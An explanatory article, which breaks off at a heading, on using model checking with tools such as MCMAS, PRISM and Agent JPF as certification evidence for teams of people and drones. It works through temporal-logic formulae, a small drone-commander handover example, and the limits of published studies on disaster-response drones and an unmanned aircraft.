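# Model checking as evidence for certifying responsible and explainable decisions in teams of people and autonomous agents

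## Mixed teams, and what it means to certify their decisions

Model checking is an automatic method for testing a design. An engineer describes a system as a finite model (the states it can be in and the steps that lead from one state to the next) and writes each requirement as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or at the next step. A program called a model checker checks whether every run the model allows obeys the formula and, if it finds one that doesn't, returns that run as a counterexample. Engineers have used the method on communication protocols, air traffic control systems and wheel brakes, as Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020) describe in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*.

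Over the past fifteen years or so, researchers have proposed model checking as evidence for regulators deciding whether to approve machines that make their own decisions. A newer proposal extends it to teams in which people and machines decide together. In *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives*, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn (2023) tried this on a model of drones and their commanders in disaster response, and called the result a step toward evidence for certification. The size of that step depends a good deal on what such a team is and what a certificate is.

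### Teams without a fixed chain of command

Jennings, Moreau and colleagues (2014) named these teams human-agent collectives. Their members, people and software agents, share tasks and pass authority between them while pursuing their own goals as well as common ones. An agent here is a program, or a machine controlled by one, that acts without waiting for instructions, though in formal models the word also covers the people. Either a person or the software can lead, and the lead can change partway through a job.

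Their example is the aftermath of a major natural disaster. First responders, aid organisations, reporters and locals are in the area. Some have drones, and some have home-made sensors. Two weeks after the Fukushima accident, local people had built and set up more than 500 Geiger counters. At the start of the day, everyone registers what they have and what they want to do, such as searching near the school or finding out whether a district has running water. A person or a software agent then drafts a plan. Responders change it, perhaps by adding waypoints or by arguing that an omitted task is more important than one in the plan. The agents replan around the changes, and this continues until the parties agree. Then drones run out of power, responders tire and more urgent tasks come in, so much of the planning starts again.

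Authority shifts between people and agents during the response. A group of drones may begin with orders to photograph an area on their own and not to disturb the responders until they have finished. One drone may then ask a person for help manoeuvring in a tight space to get a particular view of a building, or the drones may detect something important enough to justify an interruption. As the effort grows to hundreds of responders, volunteers and drones, the coordinators may rely more on agents to allocate the work. They may also step back in if they notice the agents misjudging people, for instance because fatigue has slowed a crew down. This picture is partly speculative, but *HAC-ER* (Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues, 2015) describes a prototype disaster-response system of this kind, which emergency responders validated.

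A tool with an operator is much simpler than a mixed team. Someone with a hammer has full control of it, knows why it works, knows the rules for its use and knows when an emergency might justify breaking them. Full autonomy is the other extreme, where a system performs all its tasks and no person ever needs to intervene. Fisher and colleagues describe several grades in between, adapted from a scale for road vehicles. Under partial autonomy, for example, the machine has full control but the operator must watch and be ready to intervene at once. Under conditional autonomy, the operator can look away but must respond to a request.

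A human-agent collective has no single place on that scale. Within one flight, the drones in the example start near the top, drop almost to remote control at the awkward building, and climb again afterwards. So a certifier learns little from asking how autonomous the drone is, and more from asking who holds authority in each situation and how that authority is transferred.

The shifting lead also makes failures hard to trace. *Trustworthy Human-AI Partnerships* (Ramchurn, Stein and Jennings, 2021) gives an example from disaster response. Drones take aerial pictures, which people and image-recognition software classify together. Other people choose targets for food delivery and allocate them with the help of planning agents. The delivery drones and their operators then revise the routes together, and a person may take the controls for finer work. A mistake by any participant could lead to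 a lost food package or an accident, and working out who is liable is difficult both computationally and legally. The paper argues that even if each machine were simple, the interactions among many machines and people would still be hard to predict, control or certify. It also acknowledges that the 2014 framework did not address how a team should manage failures. The 2014 article had asked who, or what, would be accountable for an outcome, but did not answer the question.

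### Regulation, standard, certificate

Fisher and colleagues distinguish between regulations, standards and certification, which people often confuse in everyday speech. Regulations are the rules, policies and laws that an acknowledged authority sets to ensure that systems are safe in design and operation. A standard is a document, usually written by a panel of experts, that gives guidance on how to prove compliance. In certification, an independent body determines that a system complies with the regulations, which involves what Fisher and colleagues call "a legal, rather than scientific, assessment".

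Unlike the validity of a proof, certification depends on who assesses the evidence. A body with the standing to issue a certificate must judge the evidence sufficient, and another body might have judged differently. *Verifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Dennis and Webster, 2013) describes the process as a negotiation in which the applicant submits evidence to convince a legal authority that the relevant safety requirements have had proper attention. A model checker's output can be part of that evidence, but it cannot replace the authority's decision.

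Verification means showing that a system or model meets its stated requirements, while validation means showing that those requirements and the model are the right ones. Most problems with a proof come from verifying a system against the wrong requirements or with the wrong model.

Fisher and colleagues give the example of an automated air traffic control system that must keep the airspace free of conflicts between aircraft. Software that grounds every aircraft passes verification, because an empty sky has no conflicts, but nobody wanted that result. The requirement left out that aircraft are supposed to fly. The repair is to add a second requirement that the system grant every take-off request within a reasonable time, apart from listed exceptions. Running the checker again on the original formula would never have exposed the omission, so someone who understood the purpose of air traffic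 control had to find it by examining the requirement.

The same goes for the model. Fisher and colleagues describe model checking as "garbage-in, garbage-out". If the model leaves out a way a radio can fail, the checker will not search the runs where the radio fails that way.

### What aviation left to the pilot

Aircraft requirements could leave out much common sense because the pilot supplied it. According to Fisher, Dennis and Webster, arguments for certifying aircraft usually assume that a pilot with the right information and capabilities will act to keep the aircraft safe, and the analysis rarely goes further: "the human is assumed to be benevolent." Fisher and colleagues similarly observe that certifiers expect trained drivers and operators to behave professionally, though no system requirement spells out what that means.

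Licensing tests a pilot's skills and knowledge of the rules. It can leave out most of the other things a pilot needs because nearly everyone who could sit the exam already has them. Pilots want to live, so they will not crash on purpose. They know that passengers need time to fasten their seat belts, and they can tell that a noise is a bad sign even if they have never heard it before. They would also notice if a wing came off, so no rule requires the operator to keep checking for that. Software has none of this unless an engineer builds it in, and a certifier can hardly check for it until somebody has written it down.

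Judgement about when to break a rule is harder to write down. Fisher and colleagues imagine a drone that is certain to crash. It can cross a geofence (a virtual boundary on the map) and crash in the unpopulated area behind it, or obey the geofence and crash where people live. A competent remote operator would tell air traffic control about the violation and cross. A program that ranked the geofence above everything else would obey it and might kill someone. So the engineers have to state the rules and rank them by importance.

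Regulators are already dealing with this shift. The US aviation regulator has proposed a rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the rule was still under federal review in early December 2026. Its preamble, quoted in *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (DroneXL, 2025), argues against requiring a pilot's certificate, partly because growing autonomy changes what the pilot does. If nobody on the ground needs a certificate, something else has to guarantee what the certificate used to.

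Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from the human licence, listing what it tests and what it implicitly assumes, and then deciding how to assess each item in software. The exams themselves do not carry over, because a program could store every answer and be unable to apply any of them. Written exams work for humans because people have limited memory and must reason about the answers. For software, scenarios that require applying the knowledge would be a better test, and a formal proof might be enough for some items.

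Fisher, Dennis and Webster stress that a safety analysis can examine an autonomous agent's choices in detail, whereas it has to trust a pilot's intentions. This advantage applies to what they call rational agents, which are programs with explicit goals and explicit reasons for each choice. They grant that the reasons behind a neural network's actions are often opaque. A human-agent collective offers only part of the advantage, because it still includes people. When a commander takes manual control of a drone, the decisions pass from a program that a certifier can inspect to a person whose good judgement the certifier assumes, until the commander hands control back.

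### Temporal logic in plain words

Requirements written in ordinary language often use words like "whenever" and "until", which readers interpret differently. Temporal logic gives each word a precise meaning. The version in the drone study treats the future as a tree. The present state is the trunk, and the tree branches wherever more than one thing can happen next, such as the radio link holding or dropping. A path is one route outward from the trunk, representing one complete way that things might go.

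Each operator has two letters. The first is A, meaning "on all paths", or E, meaning "on at least one path". The second gives the time: G for always (globally), F for eventually (now or at some later point) and X for the next state.

| Operator | Plain reading | Example for one drone |
|---|---|---|
| AG | on all paths, always | Whatever happens, the drone never goes above 500 feet |
| AF | on all paths, eventually | Whatever happens, the drone lands sooner or later |
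| AX | on all paths, in the next state | Whatever happens, the drone is on standby at the next step |
| EG | on some path, always | The drone could stay in the air for ever |
| EF | on some path, eventually | The drone could still reach its base |
| EX | on some path, in the next state | The radio link could drop at the next step |

Operators can sit inside one another. Here is a requirement from Abeywickrama and Ramchurn, cut down to a single drone:

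AG (ordered to land → AF landed)

The arrow means "if … then". The formula means that in every state the team can reach, if the commander has ordered the drone to land, then whatever happens afterwards, the drone lands at some point.

Replacing AF with AX would require the drone to be on the ground at the next step. The study uses AX for emergencies. If one drone loses communication, the commander must order the other drones to stop in the next state. Replacing AF with EF would only require that landing remain possible, so a drone that circled forever but could always land would satisfy the formula.

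Even the correct version guarantees less than it may seem to. "At some point" sets no deadline, so the formula is true whether the required event happens after ten steps or ten thousand. It is also true if the commander in the model never gives the order, because it requires nothing until the order is given.

Some temporal logics drop the A and the E and describe runs one at a time. Fisher, Dennis and Webster use one of these and add operators for an agent's beliefs, meaning information that the program holds and that may be wrong. One of their cases is a robot that searches for survivors after an earthquake. The formula requires that whenever the robot believes it can leave the area, it also believes either that it has found a person or that the area is empty. They checked the robot's program and found that the formula holds. If a survivor is under rubble, where the sensors cannot detect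 anyone, the robot records the area as empty and leaves, but the formula is still true.

The paper does not count this as an error by the robot, because the robot made the best decision it could with the information it had. That seems a fair judgement of the robot's decision-making, but a certifier also has to consider the survivor. Proving that the robot will either find the person or leave an area that really is empty requires a further assumption, that the sensors detect people accurately, and the evidence for that has to come from elsewhere.

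If a model checker proves a list of formulae about a team of people and drones, covering safety, who may take control, and which choices are ethically permissible, the certifier learns at least that no run of a particular finite model breaks any of them. Anything beyond that depends on whether the formulae capture what people mean by "safe", "under control" and "ethical", and on how closely the model resembles the team that will fly.

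## How a model checker examines people and machines together

A commander and a drone decide separately, and each has only part of the information. A model of the team has to keep them separate, because a proof about a single controller that has all the information would be about a different system. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn therefore used MCMAS, a model checker made for systems of several agents. Imperial College London distributes it as open-source software, and its developers, Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015), explain the mathematics behind it in *MCMAS*.

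### Agents, actions and joint states

MCMAS represents a team as an interpreted system. Every agent in it, human or machine, has four parts:

- local states, the situations the agent can be in, which the other agents cannot see;
- actions, the moves the agent can make;
- a protocol, which lists the actions open to the agent in each local state;
- an evolution function, which gives the agent's next local state from its present one and from the actions that all the agents perform at that step.

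A joint state lists one local state for each agent. At each step, all the agents act at once, and the team moves to the next joint state. An agent i in local state l moves to τᵢ(l, a₀, a₁, …, aₙ), where τᵢ is its evolution function and a₀ to aₙ are the actions of all the agents. The current joint state and these actions therefore determine the next joint state. Uncertainty comes from the protocols, which may allow an agent several actions, and the checker has to consider all of them.

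The model also treats the environment as an agent. It holds whatever belongs to no one in the team, such as the weather or the radio channel, and the modeller can let other agents see some of its variables. Lomuscio and colleagues use it to model an unreliable connection. A sender repeats a one-bit message until an acknowledgement arrives, and at each step the environment may let messages through both ways, in either direction alone, or not at all. Its protocol always allows all four actions, so the checker covers every pattern of lost messages.

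### A drone and a commander in six joint states

A team of one drone and one commander is enough to show how the method works. The drone is either in Cruise or in Avoid, where it is evading another aircraft, and it may switch at any step. In Cruise it can "fly on" or "swerve", and in Avoid it can "keep clear" or "resume". The commander goes from Watch to Request, then to Manual if the drone is in Cruise at that moment, or back to Watch if the drone is in Avoid. From Manual, the commander may stay or return to Watch.

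MCMAS has its own input language, ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language). In ISPL the commander looks like this:

```
Agent Commander
  Vars:
    state : {watch, request, manual};
  end Vars
  Actions = {ask, take, hold, release};
  Protocol:
    state=watch   : {ask};
    state=request : {take};
    state=manual  : {hold, release};
  end Protocol
  Evolution:
    state=request if state=watch;
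    state=manual  if state=request and
      (Drone.Action=fly_on or Drone.Action=swerve);
    state=watch   if state=request and
      (Drone.Action=keep_clear or Drone.Action=resume);
    state=watch   if state=manual and Action=release;
  end Evolution
end Agent
```

Each line under "Evolution" gives a next state and the condition for moving to it. If no line applies, the state does not change. The commander cannot read the drone's local state, but "fly on" and "swerve" are available only in Cruise, so either action reveals that the drone is cruising.

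Two drone states and three commander states make six joint states.

| Joint state (drone, commander) | Possible next states |
|---|---|
| (Cruise, Watch) | (Cruise, Request), (Avoid, Request) |
| (Avoid, Watch) | (Cruise, Request), (Avoid, Request) |
| (Cruise, Request) | (Cruise, Manual), (Avoid, Manual) |
| (Avoid, Request) | (Cruise, Watch), (Avoid, Watch) |
| (Cruise, Manual) | (Cruise, Manual), (Avoid, Manual), (Cruise, Watch), (Avoid, Watch) |
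| (Avoid, Manual) | (Cruise, Manual), (Avoid, Manual), (Cruise, Watch), (Avoid, Watch) |

The team starts in (Cruise, Watch), and from there it can reach all six.

Suppose the operator of the drone wants a guarantee that a request made during Avoid is not granted at the next step:

AG ((avoid and request) → AX not manual)

AG covers every state the team can reach, and AX covers every possible next state. Only (Avoid, Request) meets the condition on the left of the arrow, and the commander is back in Watch in both of its next states, so the formula is true.

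Now take the requirement that manual control never coincides with Avoid:

AG not (avoid and manual)

To test this, the checker works backwards from the bad state, (Avoid, Manual). It starts with a set containing only that state, and in each round it adds every state that has at least one next state already in the set. The first round adds (Cruise, Request) and (Cruise, Manual). The second adds (Cruise, Watch) and (Avoid, Watch). The starting state is now in the set, so some run leads from the start to the bad state and the formula is false. A third round would add (Avoid, Request), and then the set would stop growing.

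Following the rounds in reverse gives the counterexample: (Cruise, Watch), (Cruise, Request), (Avoid, Manual). In the last step the commander takes control because the drone is cruising, and the drone swerves at the same instant.

The two requirements are easy to confuse when written in English, because both seem to forbid manual control while the drone is avoiding something. But the request formula only covers what the drone is doing when the commander makes the request. A certifier who accepted a proof of that formula as evidence for the other requirement would draw a wrong conclusion about this team.

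The repair needs two changes. The first is to grant control only if the drone's action is "fly on". With that change alone, the next check would return a longer run, in which the commander takes control while the drone flies on, and the drone swerves a step later. A counterexample shows only one way to fail, and there may be others. The second change is to add a line that sends the commander from Manual back to Watch whenever the drone swerves. With both changes, no joint state leads to (Avoid, Manual), so the backward search stops at once with only the bad state in its set, and the formula is true.

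With this design, the commander can lose control without warning, for example while lowering a box of medical supplies. The engineers could instead forbid the drone to swerve while a person has control. That would also make the formula true, but the commander would then be the only protection against a collision. Model checking can confirm that either design satisfies the formula, but it can't determine which is better.

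### Eventually, and what an agent knows

The checker also works backwards for AF (on all paths, eventually), but it adds a state only if all of that state's next states are already in the set. For "AF manual" in the original team, it begins with the two Manual states and adds (Cruise, Request), since both of that state's next states are Manual. No other state qualifies, so the starting state is outside the set and the commander has no guarantee of ever getting control. A drone that swerves just before every request and resumes just after it can prevent the commander from ever taking control.

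A modeller who finds that run absurd can exclude it with a fairness condition, a statement that must be true infinitely often on every run the checker considers. Requiring the drone to cruise infinitely often does not exclude the run, because the drone already cruises at every second step. Requiring it to be cruising during a request infinitely often works for the original team, but fails for the repaired one, where the drone can still swerve at the moment of the grant. Abeywickrama and Ramchurn use two fairness conditions, which rule out runs where either drone in one team forever delays moving towards its task. Fairness conditions are assumptions about the team, so a certifier should see them listed beside the results they helped to prove.

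MCMAS also has an operator for knowledge. K(commander, p) is true in a joint state if p is true in every reachable joint state where the commander's local state is the same. The idea is that an agent knows a fact if nothing compatible with its own situation would make the fact false. In the original team, a commander in Manual does not know that the drone is cruising, because (Cruise, Manual) and (Avoid, Manual) are both reachable and look identical from the commander's side. After the repair only (Cruise, Manual) is reachable, so

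AG (manual → K(commander, cruising))

becomes true.

In this thin sense of "know", what the commander knows depends only on the commander's present local state and on which joint states the model contains. A tired commander who hasn't looked at the screen for ten minutes still counts as having the knowledge. The commander's evolution function uses the drone's action at each step, but that action does not affect what the commander knows afterwards unless the modeller adds a variable to record it.

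Another operator expresses common knowledge in a group. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In Lomuscio and colleagues' one-bit message example, once an acknowledgement has arrived, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit. The bit is still not common knowledge, because the receiver can't tell whether its acknowledgement got through. If the channel can lose messages, this remains true however many more messages they exchange. A radio link to a drone can be such a channel.

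### State explosion and decision diagrams

The main obstacle to model checking is state explosion: the number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of agents and variables. Ten agents with ten local states each can have ten billion joint states, and each additional yes-or-no variable can double that number.

MCMAS avoids listing states one at a time by describing each state with yes-or-no variables and storing a whole set of states as a condition on those variables. For example, the condition "the drone is in Avoid and the commander is in Manual" picks out the bad states however many other variables the model has. MCMAS stores each condition as a binary decision diagram, which works like a flowchart of yes-or-no questions ending in "in the set" or "not in the set".

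Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate how a reduced diagram saves space with a condition on three variables that is true if the first is false or if the other two are both false. A full tree tests every variable on every branch, so it has seven tests and eight answers, or 15 nodes. But if the first variable is false, the condition is already true, so the tests below that branch can be removed. Merging identical parts then leaves three tests and two answers, or five nodes. In larger cases, the reduced diagram can be smaller than the full table by orders of magnitude.

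The backward search then works on diagrams instead of individual states, so a single operation can add a vast number of predecessor states. According to *Logic Column 19* (2007), MCMAS reads the program, builds one diagram for the steps and another for the reachable states, computes the set of states where the formula is true, and checks whether the initial state is in that set.

How well this works depends on how regular the model is and on the order in which the diagram tests the variables. One test case in Lomuscio and colleagues is a puzzle in which a general must find a way to win a series of horse races against a king. With one ordering, the check took 2,450 seconds for 35 horses but only 224 seconds for 40, because the larger problem had a more regular structure. With another ordering, it took 525 seconds for 35 horses and had not finished after 24 hours for 40.

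### The drone study's model

The team in *Engineering Responsible And Explainable Models In Human-Agent Collectives* is much larger than the example but is built the same way. Two groups of people and drones search the same disaster area for casualties and resources. One group has two drones for two locations, and the other has one drone for one location. The drones share the airspace, so they have to exchange information about their availability and routes.

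The people have ranks borrowed from real emergency services. Bronze commanders, at the operational level, watch the video from their drones, can change the routes, and can take manual control to examine a place more closely or drop medical supplies. Silver commanders, at the tactical level, work from a base station, where they create tasks and draw a drone's path by hand or have a planning agent generate it. This program estimates travel times and assigns drones according to their remaining fuel. Emergency services also have a gold level, which the study leaves out.

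The first group has six agents: two drones, two bronze commanders, a silver commander and a planning agent. The second has four, one of each kind. A shared environment agent, which tracks rain, wind, visibility and risk level, brings the total to 11.

In the modelling step, one of three, Abeywickrama and Ramchurn wrote each agent in ISPL. For example, a drone moving towards its task changes to a state called AboveSafeAltitude if it climbs past 500 feet. A bronze commander enters manual control only if the drone is not performing any action from its emergency or low-battery states. The small example imitates this kind of rule. The model also includes several dilemmas, situations in which no option is clearly best, such as when a drone has lost contact with its base and must decide where to land.

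The specification step produced 31 formulae on safety, authority and ethics. In the verification step, MCMAS checked the model against these formulae and gave the engineer a counterexample when one failed. The engineer could also step through the model by hand, choosing each next state, to see whether the agents behaved as intended. The engineer uses both kinds of result to revise the design, and so repeats the three steps several times.

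The model has about 7.0 × 10³⁸ reachable states, but decision diagrams let the checker finish in 9.521 seconds. A program that visited a billion states a second would need around 2 × 10²² years.

Abeywickrama and Ramchurn take the state count as a demonstration that the approach scales. It shows that MCMAS can handle a model of this size, but it is no evidence that the model is realistic. The model has slightly more than 2¹²⁹ states, and a model of 130 unconnected light switches would have more. Adding a lamp to one of the drones, with no rule that mentions the lamp, would double the number of states without giving a certifier any new information. Making a model more realistic can even lower the count. For example, if the modeller specifies that a battery does not recharge in flight, every state that depended on such a recharge disappears.

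A large number of states does not reliably mean that a model is hard to check. In the tests by Lomuscio and colleagues, MCMAS took nearly five hours to check a card game with 14 cards. Judging by the number of variables in its diagrams, that game has at most about 2 × 10¹⁹ states, far fewer than the drone model. The tests ran on different machines, but that cannot explain much of the difference in checking time. Since the drone study gives the time for only one size of team, it is hard to say how much time a twelfth agent would add.

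The study also says that two other checkers, SMV and Spin, can take longer than its 9.5 seconds. It bases this on earlier work and did not run them on the drone model. Lomuscio and colleagues are more careful. They found MCMAS broadly in line with NuSMV, a widely used checker of the same type, and expected NuSMV to be faster on some models they had not tried.

### When every action is instantly visible

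In ISPL an agent's local states are private but its actions are public, and other agents can respond to those actions within the same step. The repair in the small example depends on this, because the commander leaves Manual in the same step that the drone swerves and so must learn of the swerve instantly.

Suppose instead that the drone's reports arrive one step late. The drone flies on while the commander asks for control. At the next step it swerves, but the latest report still shows it flying on, so the commander takes control. The team is in (Avoid, Manual) again, by the same run as before the repair. The formula, which was proved for a radio link with no delay, is therefore false when the link is delayed by even one step.

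Abeywickrama and Ramchurn raise this problem, asking how realistic it is to assume that agents can observe each other's actions immediately. They respond that they use the feature only where they need to coordinate agents. This limits how many rules depend on the assumption, but delays do the most harm in coordination, as the handover of manual control shows. The study's rule for a lost radio link is even less realistic, because it has the commander stop the other drones in the very next state. A real commander would learn of the loss when messages stopped arriving, and would have to wait some time before treating the silence as a fault.

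A modeller can represent a delay in ISPL but, according to *Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (2018), has to do it by hand, with extra variables and evolution rules in each agent. In the small example, the commander would need a variable for the last action reported, with four possible values, which could increase the number of joint states from six to 24. A model of 11 agents would need many such variables, though the states they add would correspond to something that can go wrong.

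### Other checkers for teams of agents

Changing patterns of communication, like delay, are awkward to express in MCMAS. *R-CHECK* (2022), which presents a rival checker, criticises MCMAS for its fixed communication structure. R-CHECK can represent agents that change whom they talk to as they run. This matters for human-agent collectives, whose members and lead can change during a job, and R-CHECK can test temporal formulae about such changes.

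The number of agents in a standard MCMAS model is fixed too, so a proof for three drones does not automatically extend to four. Imperial College London's *Verifying Unbounded and Open Systems* offers experimental variants that relax this limit. With MCMAS-P, the modeller describes each kind of agent once, and the tool searches for a team size beyond which adding more agents cannot change the result. If it finds one, checking teams up to that size covers all larger ones, though the search may fail even where such a size exists. MCMAS-OP handles open systems, which agents can join and leave.

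Much of the recent work concerns strategic ability, the power of an agent or group to bring something about whatever the others do. MCMAS can check this in a logic called ATL. In the small example, the commander has no strategy that guarantees getting manual control, because the drone can always be in Avoid when the request comes. Strategic ability is harder to check when agents see only part of the situation, since an agent must act the same way in any two states it can't tell apart. *STV* (Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik, 2019) presents a tool for that case, which it describes as hard both in theory and in practice.

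*VITAMIN* (2024) treats the type of model and the logic as separate components that developers can combine. The newest of these checkers, *ATL*AS* (Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli, 2025), handles ATL*, a richer logic that can express, for instance, that a commander has a strategy ensuring that if a drone keeps asking for help, it keeps getting help. Checking ATL takes time that grows polynomially, while for ATL* the growth is doubly exponential in the worst case. The tool also assumes that agents see the whole state and remember everything that has happened, which overstates what a person watching a video feed can see and remember.

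### What the researchers did next

Both authors of the drone study have since worked on formal models closer to working systems, though neither project returned to the 11-agent team.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, studied five robots that fetch carriers of coats and bags in a public cloakroom and must not block the fire exit. They filled in the formal model with data from 1,000 runs of a simple simulator and ten of a more realistic one, each covering 200 seconds. Then they tested the requirement with PRISM, a checker that can also calculate probabilities, and ran five trials with physical robots. The requirement failed in the model, in simulation and in the physical trials. The model therefore correctly predicted that the real robots would fail, but it was less accurate about how badly. A robot was in the forbidden zone for 46 seconds on average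 in the realistic simulator, and for 73 seconds in the physical trials.

The model is based on observations from recorded runs, whereas the drone study's model has no such basis. The check is still exhaustive in that it covers every run of the model, but the model contains averages from the simulations, so the proof leaves out any rare event that never occurred in them or that the averaging hid.

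Ramchurn's later project tested a model checker with human operators. In *A User Study Evaluation of Predictive Formal Modelling at Runtime* (2025), Abioye, Hunt and colleagues had 180 participants run simulated drone deliveries. Each had 40 parcels to deliver and could add or remove drones, with more drones costing more. During the mission, PRISM repeatedly estimated when the chance of having delivered everything would reach 99 per cent, and the screen showed the operator that time. The researchers gave some participants random predictions instead, to test whether any prediction would help, even an inaccurate one. The real predictions improved the team's performance without significantly increasing the operators' workload.

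The model in that experiment did not prove anything about the operators, and PRISM estimated the probabilities by sampling runs instead of covering them all. The researchers also removed unexpected drone failures to spare the participants stress. But the participants were real people who could hesitate or misjudge a number in ways that no protocol had listed, whereas a commander in the drone study can do only what the ISPL program allows.

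## Safety: turning rules of flight into formulae

Engineers divide temporal requirements into safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. If a drone must never fly above 500 feet, a recording up to the moment it exceeds that height proves that it broke the rule. No recording can prove that a drone broke the rule "land eventually", because a drone that has circled for a week might still land. Only a run that continues forever without a landing breaks that rule, and in a finite model the checker finds such a run as a loop of states.

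Many rules that people call safety rules have a trigger and a required response, such as taking avoiding action if another aircraft approaches. A formula that requires the response "eventually" is a liveness property, even though its purpose is to prevent a crash. If the response must come in the next state or within ten seconds, the formula is a safety property, because an observer can identify the moment when the deadline was missed. A complete rule about approaching aircraft combines the two, since the drone must respond and must not hit anything before the response takes effect.

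### An aircraft that acts on beliefs

Webster, Cameron and colleagues (2014) made the fullest early attempt to put such rules into formulae, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. They programmed the decision-making part of an unmanned aircraft as a belief-desire-intention agent, which stores beliefs (mostly what its sensors have reported), desires or goals, and intentions, which are the actions it has committed to. The researchers stress that these terms are metaphors and don't imply that the program has a mind. The agent also has a set of plans, each with a triggering event, a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of things to do. One plan starts when the agent learns that the aircraft has landed. If the agent believes the aircraft was on approach to its destination, it changes the flight phase to "landed"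 and asks for the fuel level.

The agent, called the Executive, flew a simulated aircraft through UK civil airspace. It polled seven subsystems in turn for updates, including air traffic control, the fuel gauge, the route planner and a sensor for nearby aircraft. The Executive decided when to taxi, cruise or take avoiding action, and a separate flight control system moved the control surfaces.

With MCMAS, an engineer describes each agent in a modelling language, and the description may differ from the flight software. Webster and colleagues used Agent JPF, which checks the agent program itself. It builds on Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs a Java program and tries each possibility wherever more than one thing could happen next. Only the surroundings are modelled, using stand-ins for the subsystems that may or may not report an intruder, a clearance or a change of weather. Checking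 the program itself is slower. In an earlier report, *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues (2011) found that checking a simple model of an aircraft's decisions took milliseconds, while checking an agent program that did the same job took minutes or hours.

The 2014 work covers 23 properties. Eight come from the Rules of the Air, the UK regulations for pilots. The other 15 come from interviews with experts about airmanship, the unwritten good practice expected of a competent pilot. One of these requires the Executive to keep asking air traffic control for instructions for as long as it runs. Another requires it to stop pursuing a mission that it has completed, which is "almost too obvious to state" for a human commander, but the program needed an explicit rule.

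### Three rules, one formula

Three of the Rules of the Air concern collisions, and all three became the same formula:

G (B intruder → F B emergency-avoid)

G and F mean "always" and "eventually" as before, but there is no A because this logic describes one run at a time. B means "the Executive believes". Under this formula, whenever the Executive believes that an intruder is on a collision course, it must eventually believe that it has entered the flight phase called "emergency avoid". The rules of flight themselves differ a good deal from the formula, and Webster and colleagues connect the two with assumptions about the rest of the aircraft.

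| Rule of the Air | What the formula leaves to assumption |
|---|---|
| Two aircraft meeting head-on each turn right | The route planner chooses a route to the right |
| The commander takes all possible measures to avoid a collision | The design offers no other measure |
| No aircraft flies so close to another as to create a danger of collision | The sensor detects every intruder, and the planner's routes avoid other aircraft |

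The argument about "all possible measures" is the least satisfactory, because it makes the rule easier to meet for a less capable machine. It is correct for this aircraft, whose Executive can respond to an intruder only by changing the flight phase. But a human pilot could also warn the other crew by radio, and UK guidance at the time was that unmanned aircraft should behave equivalently to manned ones.

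The last rule in the table is a prohibition, but its formula requires only that the Executive eventually respond by entering the avoidance phase. An Executive that did so a minute after the collision would satisfy it. The 2011 report had a stricter version of the head-on rule, in which an agent that believes an object is approaching must, in the same state, believe that its direction is right. To test this version, Webster and colleagues changed the agent's code so that avoiding a collision no longer took priority over navigation. The agent would start turning right and then turn left to follow its route, and model checking detected the error. The same behaviour would satisfy the 2014 formula, provided the agent entered the avoidance phase at some point.

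Both versions concern what the agent believes about an intruder. As with the earthquake robot, the formula stays true when a sensor misses something, in this case even if the aircraft crashes. The 2011 report also used PRISM to model a sensor that detects 95 per cent of approaching objects, and calculated that the aircraft would always avoid objects that were really there in 87 per cent of runs. The figure is lower than 95 presumably because one flight can include several encounters.

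### A bug that the test flights missed

One of the airmanship properties requires the Executive to eventually delete every belief it forms about its fuel level. Otherwise an old reading could remain beside a new one, and the Executive might approve a route using the wrong figure.

Webster and colleagues checked this property after flying the aircraft in their simulator. Agent JPF found a violation after 5 minutes and 41 seconds, having covered 28 new states. In the failing state, the aircraft was parked at Sumburgh airport at the end of its mission, still holding a belief that it had 200 litres of fuel left. The fault was in the Executive, which received three fuel updates per mission but deleted only two, leaving the one from before the first taxi. The researchers had first suspected the landing plans, which contained the last fuel check, but those were correct.

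They added the missing deletion and ran the check again. This time it found no errors, after 1 hour, 58 minutes and 46 seconds and 365 new states. The check had to cover everything to prove there were no errors, whereas a search for a bug can stop at the first one. The simulated flights had missed the bug because the aircraft always carried plenty of fuel, so a wrong reading never changed a decision.

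The repair removed a real fault, but the property addresses the danger only indirectly. An agent that always deleted its old reading just after receiving the new one would satisfy the property, yet would still briefly hold two readings each time. A safety property requiring that the Executive never believe in two different fuel levels at once would address the danger directly.

### The missing 309 feet

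Rules with numbers in them were harder to formalise. The Rules of the Air forbid flying within 500 feet of a person, vessel, vehicle or structure, and Webster and colleagues took the same distance as the minimum between aircraft. Their first model of the surroundings had no distances, only messages such as "intruder", so they built a second in which both aircraft had positions, headings and speeds. They also cut the Executive down to the plans it needed for avoiding traffic. The new formula was a safety property requiring that the Executive never believe the separation is unsafe. The model adds that belief exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet.

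They checked a single encounter, with an intruder flying straight at the aircraft, and varied the sensor's range from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. The formula was true in all roughly one thousand cases.

With the sensor at full range, the closest approach was 1,129 feet in the model and 820 feet in the flight simulator. At least part of the 309-foot difference arose because the modelled aircraft changed heading instantly, while the simulated one turned at 0.83 degrees per second and so moved out of the way later. With that turn rate added, the closest approach in the model fell to 929 feet, and the formula was still true at every sensor range.

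The corrected model overestimates the separation by 109 feet. This doesn't change the verdict when the limit is 500 feet, because the simulator's 820 feet is well above it. If the limit had been 900 feet, however, the encounter would have passed in the corrected model but failed in the simulator. A certifier therefore needs to know the size of the margin and of the modelling error, as well as the verdict.

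Adding detail to the model also reduced coverage somewhat. The simple model sends the "intruder" message in every situation where it could arrive, so the check covers all the Executive's reactions to it. Webster and colleagues point out that in a detailed model, an intruder may never approach head-on. The sensor then never triggers, and the checker never examines the part of the program that responds.

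### The drone team's rules

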